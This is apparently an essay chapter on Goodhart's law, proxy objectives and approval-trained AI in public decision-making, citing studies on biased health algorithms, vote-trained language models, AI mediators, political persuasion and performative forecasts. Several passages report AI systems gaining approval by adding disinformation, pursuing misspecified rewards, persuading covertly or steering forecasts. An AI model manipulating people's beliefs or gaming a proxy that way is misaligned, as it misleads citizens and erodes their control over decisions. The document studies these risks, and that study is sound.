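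The programme was meant for the patients with the greatest need. Insurance records include cost but not need, so the developer trained the model to predict how much each patient would cost in the coming year. Cost was a plausible substitute because sicker people cost more on average. The model did not use race as an input, and it predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059.

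At the same score, however, the Black patients were sicker. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions because they received less care, for reasons that probably include poverty, distrust and the way doctors treated them. Predicting cost accurately therefore meant underestimating Black patients' needs relative to those of White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that closing the health gap at the cut-off would have raised the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

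They then trained three new models in the same way on the same data, and changed only the target:

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

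Any of these targets is defensible, and the models differ much less in overall performance than in which people they select. By choosing cost, the developer had built a model to predict who will be expensive rather than who needs help. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check, because it reliably measures how much care people use. Researchers found the problem only when they compared the health of two groups with the same score.

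The bias could also be largely corrected. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health cut the excess to 7,758, a fall of 84%. This is encouraging, but it required researchers from outside the company to have access to the model's inputs, outputs and objective, which outsiders rarely get.

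A model can be trained on the wrong outcome even when that outcome has the right name in the data. Suppose a child-welfare office wants to predict which children will come to harm if it does nothing. One type of child comes to harm 40% of the time without help and 10% of the time with it, and the office has nearly always helped such children. Its records therefore show harm in little more than 10% of these cases. A model trained on those records will rate the children as low-risk, and the office may stop helping them even though its help was working. One remedy is to train the model only on children who received no help, which works if the records contain whatever led the office to help some children and not others, and if enough similar children went without help.

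Language models increasingly write such analyses. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to build predictors for child welfare, health care and employment. When the request gave no hint about the problem, the six older models never handled it correctly in child welfare or health care. The five newer ones did so in 23% of child-welfare answers and 2% of health-care answers. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare answers, the text mentioned the problem but the code did not address it. The success rate was 99–100% when the request spelled out the target, the assumption and the method, so the models could do the task but needed to be told what question they were answering. Relying on the analyst to notice the problem may not be enough. Zhang and Coston cite a study by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the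 outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

Predicted cost was a poor measure of need from the start, but other measures are good until people act on them. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse "once pressure is placed upon [them] for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

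The social scientist Donald Campbell had a related idea, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, thinks he probably had it first. Campbell's law is more about people. The more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more reason people have to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor.

These sayings cover several different problems. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four.

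*Regressional* effects come from luck. A city tries ten job-training schemes and expands the one with the best results. Some of that scheme's success was probably due to a good year for local employers, so its results get worse after the expansion. This happens with any imperfect measure, even when nobody cheats.

*Extremal* effects arise when a policy takes the city outside the conditions in which analysts studied the measure. The survey formula for the €14 million budget recommended spending only €1 million on libraries. If no past budget gave them less than €3 million, the prediction for €1 million was extrapolated from higher spending. At €1 million, half the branches might have to close, and residents could react much more strongly than a smooth curve predicts.

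*Causal* effects occur when officials change the measure without changing the underlying cause. Children whose homes contain many books tend to do well at school, so a government might post a box of books to every family. If the reason is that educated parents both buy books and help with homework, the extra books won't improve exam results.

*Adversarial* effects occur when other people have goals of their own. The usual story is that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them, although Manheim and Garrabrant call this a supposed event. Similarly, if a regulator requires banks to hold capital reserves of 3%, defined in a particular way, accountants will rearrange the balance sheet to meet the definition, and the ratio becomes a worse guide to which banks are safe. Another example would be firms that collude to make an Albanian tender look competitive.

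These mechanisms need different responses. Auditors can catch colluding bidders, but auditing doesn't help when a job-training scheme scores well by chance.

### Picking the best of a thousand policies

The regressional effect is simple enough to calculate. Let each policy's true value be a random number from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About one policy in six is then worth more than 1. Let the error in measuring it be another such number, independent of the first. The proxy is the sum of the two:

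proxy = goal + error

The city adopts whichever policy has the highest proxy score. On average, this happens:

| Policies searched | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value | True value of the best policy available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

On average, the winner's true value is half its score, because true values and errors vary equally and the score doesn't show which of them made it high. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the true value would average only a fifth of the winning score.

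Searching through 1,000 policies instead of 10 doubles the gap between the promised and actual benefit, from 1.09 to 2.29, but it also doubles the actual benefit. A mayor who promises 4.58 and delivers 2.29 will look dishonest, but the city is still better off than if she had considered only ten policies. The exaggeration is harmful when the city is deciding whether to act at all. If the policy costs the equivalent of 3, its score of 4.58 makes it look worthwhile even though its true value is only 2.29.

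Choosing the option with the highest estimated value is riskier when some estimates are much less accurate than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a typical error of $2. The other five would lose $20 each, and their estimates have a typical error of $100. None of the estimates is biased, yet choosing the highest one picks a losing action about nine times in ten, because the highest estimate is usually one inflated by a large error. In politics, the least accurate estimates are often those for schemes nobody has tried.

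### Heavy-tailed errors

More searching kept helping in the table because very large errors are rare under a bell curve. An error above 5 occurs in about one in 3.5 million policies. Suppose now that one policy in 1,000 also has a fault in its data that adds 20 points to its score.

With ten policies, the fault hardly matters, and the winner's average true value is still about 1.08. With 1,000 policies, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the fault. If so, a faulty policy wins, and its true value is usually ordinary. The winner's average true value falls to about 0.97, so the city would have done better to consider only ten policies.

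A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. An extremely high score may come from a very good policy with a fairly large error, or from an ordinary policy with an enormous error. When errors are heavy-tailed, the second explanation is often more likely.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed the case where the true value lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law, a common type of heavy-tailed distribution. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected policies first rises, then drops sharply, and ends up no better than that of a policy picked at random.

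Optimising a proxy can backfire even when it correlates highly with the goal. For errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results suggest that with a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49% of options can backfire. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely taking only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are instead normal and the correlation is 0.99, their formula implies that the proxy stops being informative at roughly the top one in 50 billion. Correlations of 0.99 are very rare in social science, and in practice nobody knows the exact shape of the errors far out in the tail.

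El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suspect that errors become heavy-tailed when a system changes the people it serves. They simulated 100,000 versions of a simple recommendation algorithm for a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it shows him. The proxy underestimated the drift, but its correlation with the goal was 0.8. The version that scored highest on the proxy, at 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. They acknowledge that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about the real world.

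### A good that nobody measures

Instead of measuring something badly, an objective can leave it out altogether. Suppose a city has €10 million for roads and youth clubs. If it spends x million on roads and y million on clubs, its residents' welfare is

√x + √y

The city starts with €3 million for each and leaves €4 million unspent. Sensors measure the condition of the roads, but nobody measures what the clubs do for teenagers, so the city tells an optimiser to make x as large as possible.

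| | Roads (x) | Youth clubs (y) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 3.46 |
| Unspent money goes to roads | 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| All money goes to roads | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |

The optimiser first puts idle money to use, which gets the city most of the way to the best possible result. After that, it can improve the roads only by taking money from the clubs, and each euro it moves does more harm than good, even though the road sensors' readings keep improving.

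Welfare stays above its starting level until the clubs have only about €100,000 left. For most of this process, an official who periodically checked on the residents could truthfully report that they were better off than at the start. Most of the net loss comes at the end, when the last clubs close.

In the model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), people want more of several things, but resources are limited. The optimiser's objective rewards only some of these things, and it pursues that objective as far as it can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, if two conditions hold, welfare will eventually fall below any given level, whatever search method the optimiser uses.

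One condition is mathematical compactness, which means roughly that going far enough in any direction leads either to something impossible or to something people would hate. Diminishing returns guarantee this, as long as each thing contributes to welfare and uses resources separately from the others. The other condition is that at least one of the neglected things can get bad enough. If compactness fails, the disaster is no longer guaranteed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an optimiser can then pursue at least one incomplete objective to the limit while welfare keeps returning to an acceptable level.

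Because youth clubs have diminishing returns, each further cut to their budget does more harm, but the budget can't go below zero, so welfare can't fall below 3.16. A law that reserved €1 million for them would keep welfare from falling below 4.00, which is better than the start. The result also depends on where the city starts. If it had been spending only €2 million on each service and leaving more than half its money idle, its welfare would have been 2.83, and even an optimiser that put everything into roads would have improved it.

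The theorem is therefore most worrying for neglected things that can become very bad, such as public trust or safety from epidemics, and for a government that is already reasonably well run. It also assumes that nobody changes the objective during the optimisation. That is a strong assumption in a place with newspapers and elections, but a weaker one if the decisions are automated and nobody measures what has been lost.

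An objective can also go wrong by rewarding a step towards the goal as well as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that has to pass through a stepping stone to reach its real goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, but the agent then spends a long time in a state that earns nothing. Waiting on the stepping stone carries a small penalty. If the objective mistakenly gives even a twentieth of the large reward for each period on the stepping stone, the best plan is to stay there forever. Similarly, if a job centre gives its software a little credit for every week a person spends in training, the software could end up keeping people in training.

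### When optimising a proxy does no harm

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that some proxies never become harmful and that stronger optimisation doesn't always make outcomes worse. The effect of optimising a proxy depends on the measure, the options and the environment.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish four things that can happen as selection by the proxy gets stricter:

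| Outcome | What happens to the proxy and the goal |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The proxy stays informative, and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The proxy stops distinguishing between the remaining options, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

The search through 1,000 policies with normally distributed errors was harmless, and Manheim's basketball example shows why. Taller people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest person is probably not the best player. A coach who knew only people's heights would still do well to pick from the very tallest.

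Earlier work had assumed that the error is unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption. If goal and error are both normal, the average true value of the selected options grows in proportion to the cut-off score, and the proportion is

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to rise together. With a = b = 1 and c = 0 the result is one half, as in the table of policies. The fraction is positive whenever a + c is positive, which is the same as saying that proxy and goal are positively correlated in ordinary data. So if everything really does follow bell curves, an ordinary correlation is enough to show that choosing by the proxy will help.

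The fraction becomes negative when the errors are large and work against the goal. For example, a government might measure safety by how few crimes people report. Residents of the most dangerous districts may have given up on calling the police, which would make those districts look safer than they are and could even rank them as the safest. With normal distributions, a survey of victims would reveal this before anyone used the ranking.

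When a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, raising the proxy might not raise the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct such a case, in which large errors go together with a low true value, and the true value falls to its minimum as the proxy rises. In one version, doubling the cut-off score reduces the average true value to a quarter. The true value falls faster in their example when extreme errors are rarer, so a heavier tail isn't always worse when error and true value are related.

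El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that a proxy becomes more reliable among the highest scores if true values have a heavier tail than the errors do. This may apply in fields where a few options are far better than the rest. For example, if one vaccination programme in a hundred saves a thousand times as many lives as the others, an extremely high score probably belongs to that programme.

Small changes are also safer than large ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, close to the starting point, gains in the proxy are real gains if the proxy covers the things that currently matter most for the resources they use and the optimiser wastes nothing. This is somewhat reassuring for a city that uses software to adjust last year's budget. But it also means that a successful small trial is weak evidence about what will happen when the city lets the software make larger changes.

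Human institutions also pursue proxies, and Goodhart and Campbell were writing about people. IBM once paid its programmers by the line of code, which rewarded them for writing long programs. Manheim describes schools that are meant to produce satisfied adults, capable workers, curious minds and informed citizens, but judge themselves by grades and completion rates because those results take decades to appear. Managers forget that their measures are imperfect and start treating them as the goal.

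An optimiser that uses a proxy should therefore be compared with an official who also uses one, and the official doesn't always do better. In the hospital study, doctors could overrule the cost-based score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the health system had picked at random among people with similar scores, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Using a better target, by choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores, would have raised the share to 26.9%, a much larger change than the doctors' judgement made.

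### What greater search power changes

Optimising badly gives people some protection. A finance officer looks at perhaps five budgets, all similar to last year's, and drops any that would make her ashamed to face the librarian. Software can search every possible budget. There are about 980,000 ways to divide €14 million among three services in steps of €10,000, and more than 10²² ways to divide it among ten. Similar budgets share most of their scoring errors, so they don't count as that many independent policies, but the software is still far more likely to find one that scores highly because of a mistake. Manheim and Garrabrant conclude that Goodhart effects are especially critical for AI, because the importance of these effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy.

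That power is useful when errors are normal, since even the millionth policy is still worth examining, but it can cause the harm when the measure neglects a good. A weak optimiser that found the idle €4 million and then got stuck would leave the city with a welfare of 4.38, while a better one would go on to close the youth clubs. Switching to the better optimiser would look like an upgrade on every test the city runs, but it would leave residents worse off than if the city had never bought the software.

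The score goes up in both cases, so the city can't tell from the score which one it is in. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends validating a proxy under the same pressure it will face in use. That is good advice but difficult to follow, because an optimiser often favours policies that no government has tried. A city that has always spent between €2 million and €4 million on its youth clubs has no data on what happens to its teenagers if it spends nothing.

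## What happens when AI is trained to win approval

A city could train its software to win residents' votes on the results of its policies, instead of writing a formula for what residents want. This avoids the argument over how to weigh roads against buses, but approval is still a proxy for how well policies serve people. The software can raise approval by finding policies that serve people better, or by changing what people believe and want until they approve of a policy that serves them no better than before.

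### Two routes to a yes vote

Suppose the city plans to close the library for one more hour a week and spend the savings on faster buses. Dana, a resident, gives the plan 2 points for each minute it takes off her commute and subtracts 5 for the lost library hour. She votes yes if the total is above zero. She expects to save two minutes, so she starts out against the plan, but several things could change her vote:

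| What changes | Dana's total | Her vote |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 × 2 − 5 = −1 | No |
| The city improves the route, and she saves three minutes | 3 × 2 − 5 = 1 | Yes |
| A message falsely promises her three minutes | 3 × 2 − 5 = 1 | Yes |
| A campaign makes her care less about the library hour, which now counts for 3 | 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 | Yes |

Only the improved route makes the plan better for Dana, but all three yes votes count equally. To tell them apart, the city needs evidence besides the vote count. It could time the buses, and it could also introduce the new timetable in two similar districts and run the campaign in only one. If approval rises only in that district, the campaign is probably responsible.

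Changing someone's mind is not always manipulation. If the buses will save three minutes and Dana didn't know, telling her helps her vote for what she wants. She might also care less about the library after talking to a bus passenger who keeps missing hospital appointments, and be glad of the conversation. But rewarding an optimiser for votes favours honest persuasion over a false promise only if honesty wins more votes.

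### Democratic AI and the investment game

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at DeepMind in which researchers trained software to divide money among people playing an online game so as to win the players' votes. The software couldn't talk to the players, so it could gain votes only through the payments.

Four players receive coins in each of ten rounds. One player always gets 10, and the other three each get the same amount, between 2 and 10. Every player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and then a referee divides it among the players, who earn real money from the game.

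Koster and colleagues compared the AI's way of dividing the fund with three familiar rules. Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the others have 4 each and contribute them all. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and the rules divide it like this:

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Rich player | Each poorer player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
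| Libertarian | Everyone gets back what they put in, plus 60% | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Shares depend on what fraction of their coins people put in | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule has a weakness. When the fund is shared equally, a player who contributes a coin gets only 0.4 of a coin back, and contributions dwindled as players noticed this. The libertarian rule makes it worthwhile to contribute but leaves the initial inequality in place. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players soon contributed more, but the rich player didn't, which limited the fund.

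Training the software on live games would have been too slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues used pilot games with about 4,000 people to train neural networks that imitated human players. These virtual players also voted, favouring whichever rule paid them more relative to their starting coins, because this had best predicted how people voted in the pilots. The software was then trained by reinforcement learning, adjusting itself through trial and error to win more virtual votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten every other rule in simulated elections.

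The test involved 2,508 new participants. Each group played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under one of the familiar rules, then voted on which to use in a final paid game. The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against strict equality, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian rule, except that players who contributed less than about half their coins got almost nothing back.

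People may have liked the rule simply because it suits the way people play. To check whether the human data mattered, Koster and colleagues trained a second version on simulated "rational" players, who kept adjusting their contributions to increase their own immediate return. In a direct contest, 57.2% of new participants preferred the version trained on imitations of humans. Its results varied with the level of inequality:

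| Coins for each poorer player (the rich player has 10) | Vote share against the liberal egalitarian rule | Vote share against the version trained on rational players |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.5% | 55.4% |
| 4 | 51.8% | 51.4% |
| 6 | 58.2% | 66.7% |
| 8 | 51.1% | 64.5% |
| 10 | 64.5% | 47.9% |

When players started with unequal amounts, the version trained on rational players paid mainly the three poorer players and neglected the rich one, apparently a good way to win three of the four votes. Real rich players soon stopped contributing, which shrank the fund for everyone. In the most unequal games, the rich player held 10 of the 16 coins, so even the poorer players lost out. When players started with equal amounts, this problem disappeared and the two versions did about equally well.

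The AI's rule did not reliably beat the liberal egalitarian one when inequality was greatest. It won 47.4% of the votes in the two most unequal conditions combined, and a shortfall that small could easily be chance. Koster and colleagues also tested the AI against human referees, 61 former players whom they trained and paid £2 for each vote they won. The AI won 63.3% of those votes. The human referees had paid too little to poorer players who contributed most of what they had.

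Koster and colleagues say that their method can suggest policies but people should decide whether to adopt them, and that they are not proposing an "AI government". They also warn that software trained to win a majority may neglect a minority. This was less of a problem in their game, where the disadvantaged players were in the majority. With three rich players and one poor one, the same training would have rewarded software for looking after the rich. The researchers suggest that developers could add protections for minorities to the objective, much as laws do, but they didn't test this.

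The game also made it unusually easy for players to vote based on results. Players tried both rules before voting, and after every round they saw what everyone had contributed and received. Few voters get to live under two tax systems and compare their take-home pay.

### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) gave language models the biographies of real American congressional candidates and trained the models to write campaign statements that win votes. The models couldn't change the candidates or their policies, so they could win votes only by changing what they wrote.

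El and Zou had a model write two statements for the same candidate, instructing it to be compelling but stay faithful to the candidate's biography. Twenty simulated voters then chose between the statements. The voters were all GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing different characters. One example is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In the simpler training method, El and Zou discarded the losing statement and trained the model to write more like the winner. In the other method, the model also learned to predict the voters' comments.

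They did this with two small open models, Qwen and Llama, and then used GPT-4o to look for problems in the statements. The figures below are for Qwen with the simpler method and Llama with the comments:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes against the untrained model | – | 52.4% | – | 54.9% |
| Statements with disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
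| Statements with populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 30.01% | 23.02% | 24.97% |

The paper's abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but the vote gain is Llama's and the other two figures are Qwen's, which gained only 2.4 points. The percentages are also relative, so "22.3% more disinformation" means about 13 more statements containing disinformation in every 1,000. Still, each model both won more votes and produced more disinformation and populist rhetoric.

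The checks were fairly crude. A statement counted as disinformation only if it contained a number or quantitative claim that wasn't in the biography, so false promises without numbers weren't counted. The populism check looked for phrases such as "fight for the people", which a candidate might sincerely mean.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated voters described only by their age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again won more votes and used more populist rhetoric, but the change in disinformation averaged zero. So the evidence that training for votes increases populist rhetoric is stronger than the evidence that it increases disinformation.

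The human test covered only product descriptions, not campaign statements. People preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), which shows that winning over simulated customers can carry over to real ones. El and Zou acknowledge that elections may be different, because real voters can look things up and punish a candidate for lying.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's AI mediator, could gain approval by either route. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built it to write statements that a divided group would endorse, and optimised it for the group's approval ratings (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

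People in a small group write down their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts perhaps 32 statements for the whole group. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule uses the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The group members then criticise the winning statement, and the machine uses their criticisms to write a new one. Choosing the statement by simulated election contributed most to the machine's success, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later paper about the system.

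In experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, Tessler and colleagues found that participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes. The groups were less divided after the discussions, but just reading each other's opinions didn't have this effect.

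A group may endorse a statement because it expresses their views well, because it has changed their minds, or because it is too vague to disagree with. The high ratings for clarity and informativeness count against vagueness as the main explanation. But the ratings don't show how much people already agreed before the machine wrote anything, and the groups' views did move. If they moved because people understood each other better, the mediation worked as intended, but a mediator that quietly favoured one side could also bring a group together and earn good ratings.

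The machine gave majorities and minorities about the right weight in its first statements, but it gave minorities too much weight after it received the criticisms. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* also warns that the predicted rankings may be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English. Such a person could lose influence in the simulated election without knowing how the machine had ranked the statements on her behalf. The participants could still see the resulting statement and criticise it, so the machine's predictions weren't final.

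### What training for persuasion does to accuracy

Persuasion experiments study the second route directly. Participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talk to an AI that argues for it, and rate it again. The policy stays the same, so any rise in their ratings comes from a change in what they believe or want.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest set of experiments, covering 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. The most effective instruction, to give people plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point.

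Hackenburg and colleagues also built an optimiser for persuasion. For every reply, one model wrote at least 12 versions, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted was most likely to change the person's mind. With open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and the share of inaccurate claims by 2.2 points. Instructing a model to use facts reduced accuracy more. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given this instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. An AI model rated the claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

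They then estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive choices:

| | Average set-up | Most persuasive set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones and starts including false ones. This is mildly encouraging, because a developer could penalise false claims without necessarily making the model much less persuasive. But the developer has to add that penalty, since training for persuasion alone doesn't reward accuracy.

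Audiences may not hold speakers to accuracy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims also left people feeling they had learned a lot, just as accurate ones did.

In the same study, AI models beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. They matched the AI only after extra coaching, and only when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. This restriction cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation, which suggests that its advantage comes mostly from the amount of information it can produce.

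Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This makes persuasion a poor way to keep a policy popular for years, unless the AI keeps talking to people. It is a bigger concern just before a vote, when a change of mind only has to last until the polls close.

A vote count can also rise without anyone changing their mind, if more existing supporters turn out. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked AI models to persuade people to sign real petitions. In their two studies, a conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The set-ups that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures, and most of the extra signatures came from people who were already sympathetic. Software trained on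 election results might therefore learn to mobilise supporters and ignore everyone else.

### Persuasion in everyday use

All of these experiments paid people to have a political conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with the usual features and had 3,160 American voters use it. For eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

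The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the campaign would have shifted about 1% of the vote, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation about 21%. The chatbot found a chance to make its arguments in only 3.4% of conversations, even though Velez and colleagues had added features to encourage talk about the economy, and 40% of participants never heard them. Even among those who did, opinions moved much less than among people who had the open conversation. Participants in the secret campaign also found the chatbot more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

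This is strong evidence against the fear that a company could easily swing an election by secretly changing its chatbot's instructions. It is less reassuring about software that governments use to consult citizens. Velez and colleagues found that political conversations are rare when people choose the subject, but a system that asks residents about a proposed tax starts a political conversation every time. So would an AI delegate that checks its owner's opinion before voting. If developers trained such a system to increase approval, its conversations would be more like the open campaign than the secret one.

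Telling people that they are dealing with an AI may not protect them from being persuaded by it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which AI-written messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, and labelling them as AI-written made no significant difference. Suspicion of bias seems to matter more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. A government's system may therefore be most persuasive when people believe it is neutral, even if it isn't.

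### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Software can influence opinion without arguing for anything, and so can a forecast if people or officials react to it. In 2020 the computer scientist Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the name "performative prediction" to a prediction that changes what it predicts.

Suppose 30% of a town firmly supports a new tram and 30% firmly opposes it. The other 40% are unsure, and if left alone a quarter of them would vote yes, which makes 40% support in total. An AI predicts this correctly, and the town publishes the forecast. Now suppose unsure voters take their cue from it, so that the share of them who vote yes equals the forecast. If the forecast is f per cent, actual support will be

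30 + 0.4f

A forecast of 40% produces 46% support. If the AI then raises its forecast to 46%, support rises to 48.4%. With further corrections, the forecast and support both settle at 50%. Researchers call such a forecast performatively stable because it needs no correction once people have reacted to it. The AI's forecasts would now look perfect, but support is ten points higher than it would have been without them.

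Voters who follow the crowd cause a worse problem. Suppose all the unsure voters back whichever side the forecast puts ahead. If the AI predicts 30% support, the tram gets 30%, and if it predicts 70%, the tram gets 70%. Either forecast would be accurate, so the AI could decide whether the town gets a tram by choosing which one to make. Training it for accuracy gives it no reason to choose one over the other, but training it for approval gives it a reason to predict 70%.

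Real voters follow forecasts less reliably than this, and some react the other way, for example by staying at home when their side looks certain to win. The size and direction of the effect would vary from vote to vote. Keeping the forecast secret doesn't remove the problem if officials still act on it. If a city predicts that few people in a district will use the library and cuts its opening hours, visits will fall and the prediction will look right.

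El and Zou point to a similar loop in persuasion. A model that learns to write what people like can gradually change what they like, and then it trains on their new preferences. People's approval of the model could keep rising even if they would have rejected the final result at the start.

One safeguard is to seal the forecast until after the vote and then compare it with the result. A city can do this while testing a system, but not once the forecast has replaced the vote, because there will be no result to compare it with.

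## How well AI can predict what citizens want

Anyone who wants to replace a vote with a forecast first has to show that the forecast is accurate. Researchers test this by having an AI predict people's answers to political questions and comparing the predictions with the actual answers. The predictions are usually more accurate than guessing, but their accuracy varies between groups, and in a close vote these differences can matter more than average accuracy.

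### Building a digital twin

A digital twin is a model built from one person's data to predict what that person would say or choose. Suppose the city wants a twin of Dana, the resident who weighed a faster bus against an hour of library time. An AI interviews her about her life and views, or she fills in a long questionnaire. Software puts her answers into a language model's prompt, with an instruction to reply as she would. The model can then predict her choice on a question nobody has asked her, such as whether to raise parking charges.

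In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built AI twins of 1,052 Americans from voice interviews of about two hours each, conducted by an AI. The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of the survey questions later put to the twins, and indirect evidence for about four in ten more. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no boss, even if she never says so.

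Building a twin doesn't always require an interview. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people using data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run for 41 years and wasn't designed for this purpose. They see the panel as a stand-in for the customer records and repeat surveys that companies already hold. So a company or government with enough records might be able to build a twin of Dana without talking to her.

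A twin becomes an AI delegate when its output counts in a decision. This is a small technical step, because the same predicted "yes" can be recorded in a researcher's spreadsheet or counted as a vote.

Much of this work goes back to augmented democracy, a proposal that the physicist César Hidalgo made in 2018. Each citizen would train a personal software agent that could express their preferences on individual policies and perhaps vote on them. People could then take part in far more decisions than they have time for now, and they would no longer have to accept a party's whole programme to get the two or three policies they care about. Voting on each policy separately could produce very different results, because a party can lose an election while holding the more popular position on every issue (Ostrogorski's paradox).

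### The Brazilian study of 67 policies

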